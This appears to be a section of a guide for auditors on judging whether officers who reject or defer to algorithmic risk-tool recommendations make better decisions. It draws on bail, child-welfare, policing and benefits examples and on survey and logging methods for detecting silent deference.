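To learn whether rejecting recommendations led to better decisions, an auditor has to compare the results of the officers' decisions with what would have happened if they had accepted every recommendation. An office might reject 15% of its tool's recommendations, record a sensible reason for each rejection, and still make worse decisions than if it had accepted them all. Auditors can score responses to planted errors because they know the right answer, but most recommendations that officers reject in ordinary work have no known right answer.

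The comparison is fair only if both intervene equally often. Suppose custody sergeants decide whether to detain or release 10,000 suspects a year, and a tool scores each suspect's risk of offending before trial. At the cut-off its designers chose, the tool recommends releasing 9,000. The sergeants release 8,000. They will probably see fewer offences simply because they detain twice as many people, which is no evidence that they choose well. The auditor therefore moves the tool's cut-off until it would also release 8,000 people, those with the lowest scores. The measure is:

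Δ = M − M*

M is the share of people who offend after the sergeants release them. M* is the share who would have offended if the sergeants had released the 8,000 lowest scorers instead. If Δ is positive, the sergeants' discretion made the decisions worse. A sergeant who detains more people than the designers recommend, but always those with the highest scores, has a Δ of zero, however many recommendations he rejects. Δ measures how well officers choose whom to detain, but not whether they detain the right number of people.

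### The outcomes nobody observes

M is easy to calculate from police records, but M* usually isn't. Suppose the year ended like this:

| Tool's score | Sergeants' decision | Suspects | Offended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Release | 7,000 | 630 |
| High | Release | 1,000 | 330 |
| Low | Detain | 1,000 | Unknown |
| High | Detain | 1,000 | Unknown |

Of the 8,000 people the sergeants released, 960 offended, so M is 12%. The tool would have released the 7,000 in the first row and the 1,000 low scorers whom the sergeants detained. Nobody knows how many of these 1,000 would have offended, because they were in custody. M* could be anywhere from 7.9%, if none of them would have, to 20.4%, if all of them would have. The sergeants chose better than the tool only if more than 330 of them would have offended.

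The sergeants may have detained some low scorers because of information the tool didn't have, such as a threat made in the police car. If the detained low scorers would have behaved like the released ones, M* is 9% and the sergeants chose worse than the tool. If 400 of them would have offended, M* is 12.9% and the sergeants chose better. Nobody can observe what they would have done if released, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe as the selective label problem. The same problem occurs in casework. If nobody investigates a report of child neglect, the office doesn't learn what an investigation would have found.

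A benefits office can avoid the problem by checking a small random sample of claims, regardless of what the tool and the caseworker recommend. A police force can't reasonably release dangerous suspects at random, so it needs a less direct method.

### What lenient decision-makers reveal

If suspects are assigned to sergeants at random, every sergeant gets the same mix of suspects on average. Strict sergeants then detain the sort of people lenient sergeants release, and researchers can use the lenient sergeants' records to see how such people behave after release.

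Suppose the most lenient sergeants release 98% of low-scoring suspects, and 9.5% of those they release offend. If none of the remaining 2% would have offended, the rate for all low scorers is 9.3%. If all of them would have, it is 11.3%. Both are below the 12% rate for the sergeants as a whole, so following the tool would have led to better decisions, leaving aside chance variation.

Often no sergeant releases every low-scoring suspect. The auditor can then plot each sergeant's release rate for these suspects against the share of those released who offend, and extend the line through the points to a release rate of 100%. The value there is an estimate of M*. This assumes the trend continues, which is reasonable if several sergeants already release 95% of low-scoring suspects but risky if the most lenient releases 70%.

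The assignment also has to be close to random. People arrested on a Saturday night differ from those arrested on a Tuesday morning, so the auditor should compare sergeants who work the same shifts. An office that gives its hardest files to senior caseworkers can't use the method on those files. Finally, the sergeants must affect the outcome only by releasing or detaining people. If lenient sergeants also refer people to drug treatment, the treatment may keep some of those they release from offending, and the estimate of M* will then be too low.

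### Bail judges who rejected 18% of recommendations

Angelova and colleagues used this approach in their 2023 working paper on 37,855 bail cases involving 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. Between October 2016 and March 2020, the judges received a report with two risk scores, a recommendation to release or detain, and some details that the tool did not use. They generally decided from this report, before a hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes. The court sat around the clock and judges rotated through the shifts, so defendants arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges almost at random.

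The law allowed these judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or commit a new crime before trial. The researchers counted either a missed court date or a new arrest as misconduct.

The judges rejected 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. The researchers estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the tool would have done at the same release rate, even though these rejection rates would reassure an auditor looking for overreliance. On average, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the tool, an increase of about 15%. The other 10% of judges did better. The version Angelova and colleagues published in 2025 in the *Review of Economic Studies* gives the same shares.

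The random assignment made this estimate possible. Without it, the researchers could conclude only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the tool, depending on whether they assumed the best or the worst about every detained defendant.

The researchers also compared the judges with a lottery that releases the same share of defendants, and estimated that 69% of judges did worse than the lottery. This result is less certain than the 2.4-point gap between the judges and the tool, which has a standard error of 0.5 points. Among released defendants, 15.9% committed misconduct, and the researchers estimate that the figure would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, this estimate implies that about 9% of those they detained would have committed misconduct if released. But the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one point. If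 the true figure were 16.7%, about 21% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, and the judges would on average have detained riskier people than they released.

The 90% is a share of judges, not of rejections. A judge can do worse than the tool overall and still be right in many of the cases where she rejected its advice. The results also don't show that the tool made judges' decisions worse, because the researchers had no group of judges working without it.

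The result also depends on the tool. In the Dane County trial, the judge set unnecessary cash bail less often than the tool alone would have. An organisation therefore can't assume from the 90% figure that its own officers' rejections do harm.

### How the better judges used their discretion

Angelova and colleagues put the judges who were each at least 90% likely to do worse than the tool in a weaker group and the rest in a stronger group. Misconduct was 3.5 points higher than under the tool in the weaker group and 1.5 points lower in the stronger group.

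The two groups rejected recommendations about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked alike in the data the tool used, so their rejection rates would not have distinguished them. Rejection rates are sometimes more informative. The researchers cite a hiring study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who overrode recommendations more often made worse hires.

The judges differed mainly in how they used information that the tool ignored. The weaker group was less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. It was more willing to release people when a pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, even though these factors did predict misconduct.

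The researchers also built a model that predicted each group's decisions from the tool's data. The weaker judges would have seen less misconduct if they had always followed the model's predictions of their decisions. The stronger judges did better than the model's predictions of theirs, which suggests they departed from their usual pattern for good reasons.

Dramatic events also affected the groups differently. After weaker judges heard the case of a defendant arrested for a killing or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts. The stronger judges' rate did not change detectably after such cases.

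An auditor can use this last test without estimating any unobserved outcomes. Suppose custody sergeants normally reject 10% of recommendations to release, but reject 20% in the week after a released suspect kills somebody. If the suspects that week are similar to those of the week before, about half of that week's rejections are probably a reaction to the news.

Some of the stronger judges' advantage may have come from the conditions they imposed rather than from their choices about whom to release. They were 9.3 percentage points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment and 12.8 points more likely to order supervision. If these conditions prevented some misconduct, the judges made better decisions without necessarily being better at spotting the tool's errors.

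Judges who had worked in law enforcement were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group. This was the only statistically significant result among eight characteristics, which also included experience, gender and political affiliation. Eight independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one such result by chance about a third of the time, so it would be unwise to conclude much about police officers from it.

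Even with about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were generally too imprecise to identify which individuals did better or worse than the tool. Differences between judges were fairly stable, however. Performance in the first half of a judge's cases correlated at 0.64 with performance in the second half, after adjusting for statistical noise. A benefits office whose caseworkers each decide 200 cases a year should use this method to evaluate the whole office or large groups of staff, not to rank individuals.

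### Child welfare workers and racial gaps

Rejecting a recommendation can also improve a decision in ways that a prediction measure does not count. Workers at Allegheny County's child welfare hotline often coped well with erroneous scores. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the workers' decisions with a hypothetical rule that would have sent every child with a score of 15 or more for investigation and nobody else. The researchers chose this cut-off partly because it would have led to about as many investigations as the workers' decisions did.

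| Share of children screened in | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone, August 2016 to May 2018 | 71% | 51% | 20 points |
| Workers with the tool, same period | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| Workers before the tool, January 2015 to July 2016 | 53% | 41% | 11 points |

The gap between Black and white children was 9 points under the workers' decisions, less than half the gap under the tool alone. It was also smaller than the tool's gap at every other cut-off the researchers tried from 10 upwards. But the workers' earlier decisions had a gap of 11 points, so they may have kept deciding much as they had before, with little influence from the tool.

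Workers departed from the rule about equally often for both groups, in roughly 35% of entries for Black children and 37% for white children. The direction differed. They screened out 22% of Black children whom the rule would have screened in, and screened in 13% whom it would have screened out. For white children, the figures were 18% and about 20%. (The text of the paper has 29.5% for the last figure, but its own totals imply 19.5%.)

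A smaller gap does not by itself show that the workers rejected the right recommendations. If they had rejected 36% of the rule's decisions at random, both groups' screen-in rates would have moved towards 50%, and the gap would have shrunk to less than 6 points. An auditor who sees a racial gap narrow should therefore ask what the officers knew about the cases where they disagreed with the tool.

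There is some evidence that workers had reasons for rejecting the tool's recommendations. In July 2021, the researchers watched and interviewed 13 workers and supervisors. Many of them thought the tool scored families too high if they had long histories with public services, and too low if they could pay for private ones. In one case, the tool gave the maximum score of 20 to a family whose child was already in custody. The worker wanted to screen the call out because an investigation would have been no use. These interviews took place three years after the decisions in the data, when the county had a newer version of the tool, so they can't establish why workers made the earlier decisions.

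The researchers also used the corrected scores instead of the faulty ones workers originally saw, so some departures in the data were not rejections of the score workers were shown.

### Why fairness and accuracy can point in different directions

By the researchers' measure of accuracy, the tool alone would have been right for 51.0% of children, compared with 46.5% for the workers. A coin flip would have been right for about 50%. The county should examine what the measure counts as right before using these figures to judge its workers.

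A decision to investigate counted as accurate if the county removed the child from home within two years or somebody reported the child again within two months. A decision not to investigate counted as accurate if neither happened. An investigation would therefore count as a mistake if the investigator found an empty fridge and arranged help with food, and the child then stayed at home and nobody made another report.

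The decisions also affect the outcomes used to judge them. Cheng and colleagues assume that an investigation makes a family more likely to lose a child to foster care, which makes the workers' decisions to investigate look right. They also assume that a family is more likely to be reported again if there is no investigation, which makes decisions not to investigate look wrong. The researchers had no random assignment to help them estimate what would have happened otherwise, so the 4.5-point difference is much weaker evidence than the comparison of the bail judges.

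The racial gap can narrow while measured accuracy falls, because the gap depends only on who gets investigated and accuracy depends on later reports and removals. If neighbours and schools report Black families more readily than white ones, as several workers believed, a tool that predicts reports will give Black families higher scores, and later reports will seem to confirm them. A worker who discounts a dubious report about a Black family helps to narrow the gap, but her measured accuracy falls if the same neighbour reports the family again.

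The smaller gap in screen-in rates was not necessarily better. If more of the Black children in these calls were in danger, some of the difference was justified, and removing it could leave children unprotected. The workers' accuracy differed less by race than the tool's, by 5.4 points compared with 13.5, but both figures rely on the same doubtful outcomes.

### When officers have aims the tool does not predict

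Officers can object that scoring their rejections against the tool's own target is bound to favour the tool. Cheng and colleagues warn that such comparisons may evaluate "workers' performance on a game that they are not playing". The hotline's workers looked for immediate dangers, such as a child left alone or a parent on drugs, while the tool predicted events up to two years away.

The objection is weaker for the bail judges, because the law gave them only one aim. Angelova and colleagues still checked whether other priorities could explain the poor results. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the tool. They also tested whether the less accurate judges were giving up accuracy for racial fairness, but found that judges who were more accurate than the tool also tended to be fairer than it.

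Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe work by Rambachan that made weaker assumptions about judges' aims, leaving open how they weigh the costs and benefits of release. He estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This is a minimum from a different set of cases, so it doesn't contradict the 90%. He also found that replacing judges where they made such mistakes improved decisions, whereas the benefit of replacing them everywhere depended on what policymakers value.

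Many caseworkers have several legitimate aims. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) examines the conflict between helping whoever is worst off and helping whoever would gain most. Suppose a homelessness service has one place in transitional housing. A man with severe problems needs it more, but a mother with a job offer is more likely to have a stable home a year later. If the tool ranks people by need and the caseworker picks the mother, whether that decision counts as an error depends on whether it is judged by need or by stable housing.

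Pokharel and colleagues also model officers who can reject only a limited number of recommendations. An officer with one rejection left and two decisions to make should use it now only if she would gain more than she can expect to gain by saving it. If the tool has an even chance of being right next time, and rejecting a wrong recommendation would gain 10 points on average, saving the rejection is worth 5 points. She should then accept a wrong recommendation today if correcting it would gain only 3 points. An auditor would count that acceptance as overreliance, although the limit caused it. Virginia's pretrial officers may face this choice because their guidelines limit overrides.

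The researchers compared the model with placements in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there had no scoring tool, so the researchers inferred the usual rule from past decisions and treated departures from it as overrides. When more people than usual had recently left transitional housing, caseworkers were less likely to deny a household a place that the rule would have given it. The odds of such a denial fell by 19% for a typical increase in free places. The study does not measure whether the overrides helped anyone. The finding suggests that an auditor should record how many places were free at the time of each decision, because a caseworker can reasonably treat two similar households differently if fewer places are free when one of them arrives.

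Officers could excuse almost any bad rejection afterwards by citing other aims. To prevent this, the organisation should decide beforehand which aims are lawful and have officers name one when they reject a recommendation. The auditor can then choose an outcome that matches that aim. If a hotline worker screens in 40 low-scoring calls because she suspects immediate danger, investigators should find such danger in a good share of those homes. If they find it in only two, she can do little to defend the other 38 rejections by saying she was pursuing child safety.

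## Asking officers when they disagree with the tool

When an officer accepts a recommendation they think is wrong, the record looks the same as if they had agreed with it. An auditor can usually find this silent deference only by asking officers, whereas a rejection is recorded, often with a reason.

A decision log can look the same whether or not a caseworker agrees with the tool. Two caseworkers might both open a payslip, spend three minutes on the file and accept a recommendation to stop a payment. One thinks the tool is right. The other has noticed that it counted a one-off bonus as regular income but, like the Polish employment advisers, doesn't want to have to explain a correction.

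An officer may disagree with the tool but follow it without saying so because she doubts her own view. If the tool turns out to be right, her deference improved the decision. To judge whether deferring was a mistake, the auditor needs a panel's opinion of the case as well as the officer's answer about whether she disagreed.

### Surveys, sampled questions and discrepancy reports

There are three practical ways to ask officers when they disagree with the tool. A periodic survey covers their general experience with it. A sampled question appears on screen just after a randomly chosen decision and is only about that case. A discrepancy channel lets officers report when the tool's information doesn't match the facts.

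| | Periodic survey | Sampled question | Discrepancy channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| When officers answer | Once or twice a year | Minutes after a decision | Whenever they notice a mismatch |
| What the auditor gets | Attitudes and reasons | A disagreement rate | Specific faults to check |
| Main weakness | Officers have to remember | It interrupts their work | Nobody knows how many mismatches go unreported |

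Surveys are good for asking caseworkers whether their manager discourages them from rejecting recommendations and whether they know how to reject one, and for comparing the answers between offices. But a caseworker who handles 200 recommendations a year can't reliably say what share of them she disagreed with.

Of the three questions, only the sampled one produces a usable rate, provided the software picks the cases at random. If officers choose which cases to comment on, they will choose the memorable ones.

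The number of discrepancy reports is hard to interpret, because a fall may mean that the tool has improved or that staff have given up reporting because nobody replied. An auditor can calculate a reporting rate only for a fault whose affected cases have all been identified. For example, if a fault gave 200 claimants the wrong income and officers reported 12 of those cases before technicians found it, the reporting rate was 6%. The number of days between the first affected case and the first report is also worth recording. In Allegheny County, call workers could see a family's real history next to a score that the false zeros had lowered, so a channel for reporting discrepancies might have exposed the fault sooner.

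Some officers will report a discrepancy and still accept the recommendation. These cases may be few, but they are the best-documented examples an auditor will find of officers deferring to the tool despite disagreeing with it, because the officer wrote down the objection at the time.

### When officers disagree in 12% of cases and reject 3%

Suppose the benefits office asks its caseworkers, after each of 400 randomly chosen decisions, whether they disagreed with the tool's recommendation. They report disagreeing in 48 cases (12%), but the log shows that they rejected only 12 recommendations (3%). They may therefore have deferred to the tool against their own view in about 9% of cases.

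The subtraction assumes that the caseworkers disagreed with every recommendation they rejected. They may have rejected some for another reason, such as an instruction from a supervisor. If so, more than 36 of the 48 disagreements ended in acceptance, so the rate is at least 9% and at most 12%. An auditor who can link each answer to the log doesn't need this assumption. With 400 cases, the 95% confidence interval for a rate of 9% runs from about 6.6% to 12.2%, or about 260 to 490 of the office's 4,000 cases a year.

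The auditor then asks a panel to review the 400 cases. In this example, the panel finds that 40 of the recommendations were wrong.

| | Disagreed and rejected | Disagreed and accepted | Agreed and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations (40) | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Right recommendations (360) | 2 | 16 | 342 |

The caseworkers corrected only 10 of the 40 errors, but they noticed another 20 and stayed quiet. Those 20 were two-thirds of the errors left uncorrected. The office would do better to find out why the caseworkers didn't speak up than to send them on a course about automation bias.

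The office should not simply tell officers to act on every doubt. That would raise the catch rate to 75%, but officers would also reject 16 more correct recommendations. If each decision has two options, the office would correct 20 mistakes and make 16 new ones. Sending doubtful cases to a colleague might be a better rule.

### How the wording can lead the respondent

Small changes in a question can produce very different disagreement rates.

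| Question | Problem |
|---|---|
| "Did you use your own professional judgement?" | Almost everybody will say yes |
| "Did you just follow the tool?" | Almost everybody will say no |
| "Would you have decided differently without the tool?" | "Yes" has two meanings |

The last question is the obvious one to ask, but it mixes up influence and disagreement. A caseworker might say yes because the tool alerted her to a change of address that she had overlooked, and she now agrees with it completely. Another might say yes because she gave in. Separate questions avoid the confusion:

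1. "Leaving the recommendation aside, which outcome does the file support?" (continue payment, stop payment, can't tell)
2. "Which outcome do you now think is right?" (the same options)
3. "If that differs from your decision, what was the main reason?" (not confident enough in my own view, no time to write a justification, expected a manager to object, instructions, other)

The disagreement rate comes from the second question. Without the "can't tell" option, an officer who has no opinion has to invent one. The listed reasons also need to include some that don't embarrass the officer, or officers will pick "other".

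An introduction such as "Officers sometimes accept recommendations they have doubts about" makes it easier for officers to admit they deferred to the tool, but it also hints at the answer the auditor expects. The office can measure the effect by showing the introduction to a random half of respondents. If 12% of those who see it report disagreeing with the tool, compared with 7% of those who don't, the wording accounts for about five percentage points, and the auditor should publish both figures.

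Many surveys ask about trust instead, which is even further from what officers do. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *Just like I thought*, asked Dutch police officers to rate statements such as "I trust that the AI used all relevant information" from 1 to 7. Officers who gave higher ratings were only slightly more likely to follow the recommendation. The article's regression implies that an officer with a trust score of 4 would follow it about 52% of the time and one with a score of 6 about 63%, compared with 50% for an officer guessing between the two options.

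*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) describes an experiment in which retired police officers and lay people used a predictive policing system with text, visual or combined explanations. The combined version increased the retired officers' stated trust, but they did not make better decisions. Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025), in *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, define appropriate reliance in police work as neither stubbornly rejecting recommendations nor complacently accepting them. A high trust score can reflect appropriate reliance if the tool is good, or complacency if it isn't.

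### Memory, pride and fear

Officers' answers become less reliable with time. If a claimant wins an appeal three months after a decision, the caseworker may sincerely but wrongly remember having had doubts all along. Asking her within minutes of the decision avoids most of this, but by then she has already seen the recommendation, which may have changed her memory of what she first thought of the file.

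Officers who want to seem independent will report disagreements they never had, while officers who are afraid of their managers will hide real ones. An auditor can't assume that the two effects cancel out, but can use the log to identify some of the false reports. If a caseworker says that the payslip contradicted the recommendation but the log shows she never opened the payslip, she probably formed that view later.

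A low response rate can distort the measured rate of disagreement. Selten and colleagues sent their survey to about 400 officers. Of these, 152 responded and 124 (31%) completed at least one scenario. Such response rates are common for voluntary surveys, and people who are annoyed by the tool may be more likely to answer than those who barely notice it. Suppose caseworkers answer 240 of 400 sampled questions and report disagreement in 29 of them, or 12%. The true rate across all 400 would be 7% if they agreed with the recommendation in every unanswered case, and 47% if they disagreed in every one. Neither extreme is likely. The auditor can narrow the range by checking in the log whether the unanswered cases had similar review times and rejection rates to the answered ones.

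Anonymity makes it safer for officers to be honest, but it prevents the auditor from linking their answers to cases. With each answer, the software can record only the type of recommendation and whether the officer accepted it, which is enough to count silent deference directly. Because the panel can't review those cases, the auditor would have to estimate separately how often the officers' doubts were justified.

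Where staff are very suspicious, the auditor can use a method called randomised response. Each officer privately tosses a coin, answers "yes, I disagreed" if it lands on heads, and answers truthfully if it lands on tails. Nobody can tell what an individual "yes" means. If p is the true disagreement rate and y is the share of "yes" answers, then:

y = 0.5 + 0.5p, so p = 2y − 1

If 56% answer yes, the disagreement rate is 12%. But the coin adds a lot of noise. With 400 answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 22%, and the auditor would need roughly nine times as many answers to match the precision of a direct question. Officers also have to believe the coin protects them, and some will answer "no" whatever it shows.

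### Recording a first judgement

The office can avoid relying on memory by asking officers for their decision before showing them the recommendation. For example, a caseworker opens a file that doesn't yet contain the tool's output and enters a decision. The software saves it with the time, then displays the recommendation. She confirms or changes her decision, and the log keeps both versions.

The auditor can then calculate the switch rate, the share of initial disagreements in which the officer switches to the tool's answer. In the example below, Officers F and G each decide 500 cases with two possible outcomes. Each officer's first judgement differs from the tool's recommendation in 100 cases, and the tool is right in 60 of those.

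| | Officer F | Officer G |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the tool was right (of 60) | 50 | 36 |
| Switched when the tool was wrong (of 40) | 10 | 24 |
| Switch rate | 60% | 60% |
| Net gain in correct decisions | 40 | 12 |

Like a rejection rate, the overall switch rate doesn't distinguish good decisions from bad ones. F usually switches when the tool is right and keeps the original answer when it is wrong, while G switches equally often in both situations. In each of G's 24 bad switches, the officer had the right answer and gave it up after seeing the recommendation, which is very direct evidence of overreliance.

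The first judgements also show that little of the agreement may be due to the tool. If F and G never abandon a first judgement that matched the recommendation, each ends up agreeing with the tool in 460 of 500 cases, or 92%. Their first judgements already matched the recommendation in 400 of those cases, so the tool changed 60 decisions for each of them, or 12% of the 500.

If the decision is a number, the auditor can measure how far the officer moved towards the recommendation. This is called the weight of advice:

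weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

A social worker first decides that an elderly man needs 10 hours of home care a week. The tool recommends 20, and she settles on 16. The weight of advice is (16 − 10) / (20 − 10), or 0.6. A value of 0 means she kept her original figure, and 1 means she adopted the tool's. The value is negative if she moves away from the recommendation and above 1 if she goes past it.

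The formula doesn't work if the first judgement equals the recommendation, and it can give extreme results when the two are close. If an officer starts at 19 hours, sees a recommendation of 20 and settles on 22, the weight is 3. The auditor should set a minimum difference beforehand and leave out cases below it. Averages can also mislead, since 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway to the recommendation or that half the staff ignored it and half copied it.

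A high weight isn't necessarily overreliance. If the officer's errors and the tool's errors are unrelated, and neither is consistently too high or too low, the weight that produces the most accurate decisions on average is:

best weight = (officer's typical error)² / ((officer's typical error)² + (tool's typical error)²)

If social workers are typically off by 4 hours and the tool by 2, the best weight for the tool's recommendation is 16/20, or 0.8. If both are typically off by 4 hours, it is 0.5. These weights apply to an average case, and an officer who can see that a particular recommendation is absurd should give it no weight.

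### When asking first changes the decision

Asking for a first judgement can change the decisions an auditor wants to observe. Caseworkers have to read the file before they can answer, which they may not do on an ordinary day. Once they have answered, they may also be reluctant to change their minds. Both effects would make them look less reliant on the tool than they usually are.

The office can measure how asking for a first judgement affects agreement with the tool by doing so in a random 5% of cases and comparing the results with the rest. If final agreement is 88% in these cases and 93% in the others, the procedure lowered agreement by about five percentage points. An office might therefore keep the procedure permanently as a safeguard for serious decisions. But it takes time, and tired staff may start clicking any answer to get to the recommendation. The office can detect some of this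 by checking the time between opening the file and entering the first judgement.

Some officers change their minds because they look at the file again. To measure how often this happens, the software can ask for a second decision in a few cases without showing a recommendation. If officers change 4% of their decisions in those cases, the auditor shouldn't attribute every change in the other cases to the tool.

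Officers on patrol often have no time to make a first judgement. Before a facial recognition alert sounds, they also have no reason to form a view about that particular passer-by, so there is nothing to record. An officer in the control room could still compare the two faces before seeing the similarity score. First judgements are easier to collect for planned patrols. At roll call, officers could mark the three squares where they would spend their free patrol time before seeing the software's map. Their vehicles' location data would show whether they changed their plans.

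### Following advice that fits

Officers may follow a recommendation more readily when it matches what they already think, which researchers call selective adherence. This tendency would protect people from errors that seem odd to an officer, but not from errors that confirm a prejudice.

Selten and colleagues tested this with 124 Dutch officers in May and early June 2021. The officers read about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, and chose between two places to intercept the fleeing suspects. A mock AI system, based on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of them. The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to find out which location would seem natural. After a cash machine robbery, for example, officers expect suspects to head for the motorway. The system recommended the expected location in some cases and the unexpected one in others, with or without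 an explanation.

Across the 294 completed scenarios, the average trust rating was about 5.3 out of 7 when the recommendation matched officers' usual judgement and 4.9 when it didn't. The difference is statistically significant but small, and both averages are above the middle of the scale. The article's claim that officers only trust recommendations that confirm what they already thought is therefore too strong. Explanations had no significant effect.

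The experiment also can't show how much the recommendations changed officers' choices. One group chose a location without a recommendation and could have provided a baseline, but the researchers left this group out of the published analysis because it did not suit their hypotheses. Neither location was known to be wrong, so the officers who went to the unexpected one were not necessarily overrelying on the system.

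Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. The 605 participants in the first experiment were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's. The researchers interpreted this as no evidence of automation bias, although participants could have relied too much on both. The second experiment, with 904 participants, had the same result and also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

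The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found no such selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the clearest finding of selective adherence was still not replicated in the sample most like frontline officers.

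The Joint Research Centre's *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) was a larger study of hiring and lending decisions, with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. The participants were not public employees, but they make similar decisions about individuals. The researchers first asked them which characteristics they valued in applicants. Each participant then chose between applicants in 12 pairs, either alone, with a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or with a "generic" one that favoured men and Germans.

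Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time. In the Commission's own summaries, EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that the overseers largely ignored the AI's advice, while EU Policy Lab (2025) emphasised that they were just as likely to follow an unfair AI as a fair one.

The advice still had an effect. Participants without AI tended to favour women, while those with the generic AI discriminated against them. An auditor who saw only the 55% might have concluded that the biased tool was harmless because hardly anyone took its advice.

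Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants followed the generic AI more often when it matched their own preferences. Their results also show that preferences influenced choices equally with and without AI, so the higher agreement may not reflect selective adherence. People would be expected to agree more often with advice that fits their preferences even if the advice had the same effect on everyone.

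| | Agreement without seeing the recommendation | Agreement after seeing it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Continue payment" | 70% | 85% | 15 points |
| "Stop payment" | 30% | 45% | 15 points |

These caseworkers accept 85% of the recommendations to continue payment and 45% of those to stop it. The tool raises agreement by 15 percentage points in both groups, even though the gap makes it seem that they listen mainly when the advice suits them. Selective adherence would mean a larger increase for the recommendations they already favoured, such as 20 points compared with 5. Either way, agreement overstates the tool's influence, most of all for recommendations to continue payment, because caseworkers would have made the same decision in 70% of those cases without it.

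The researchers also interviewed 13 of the professionals, who saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own view of what was fair. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A survey should ask whether an officer was deferring to the tool or to the employer, because someone who accepts a bad recommendation in order to follow office policy may not trust the tool at all.
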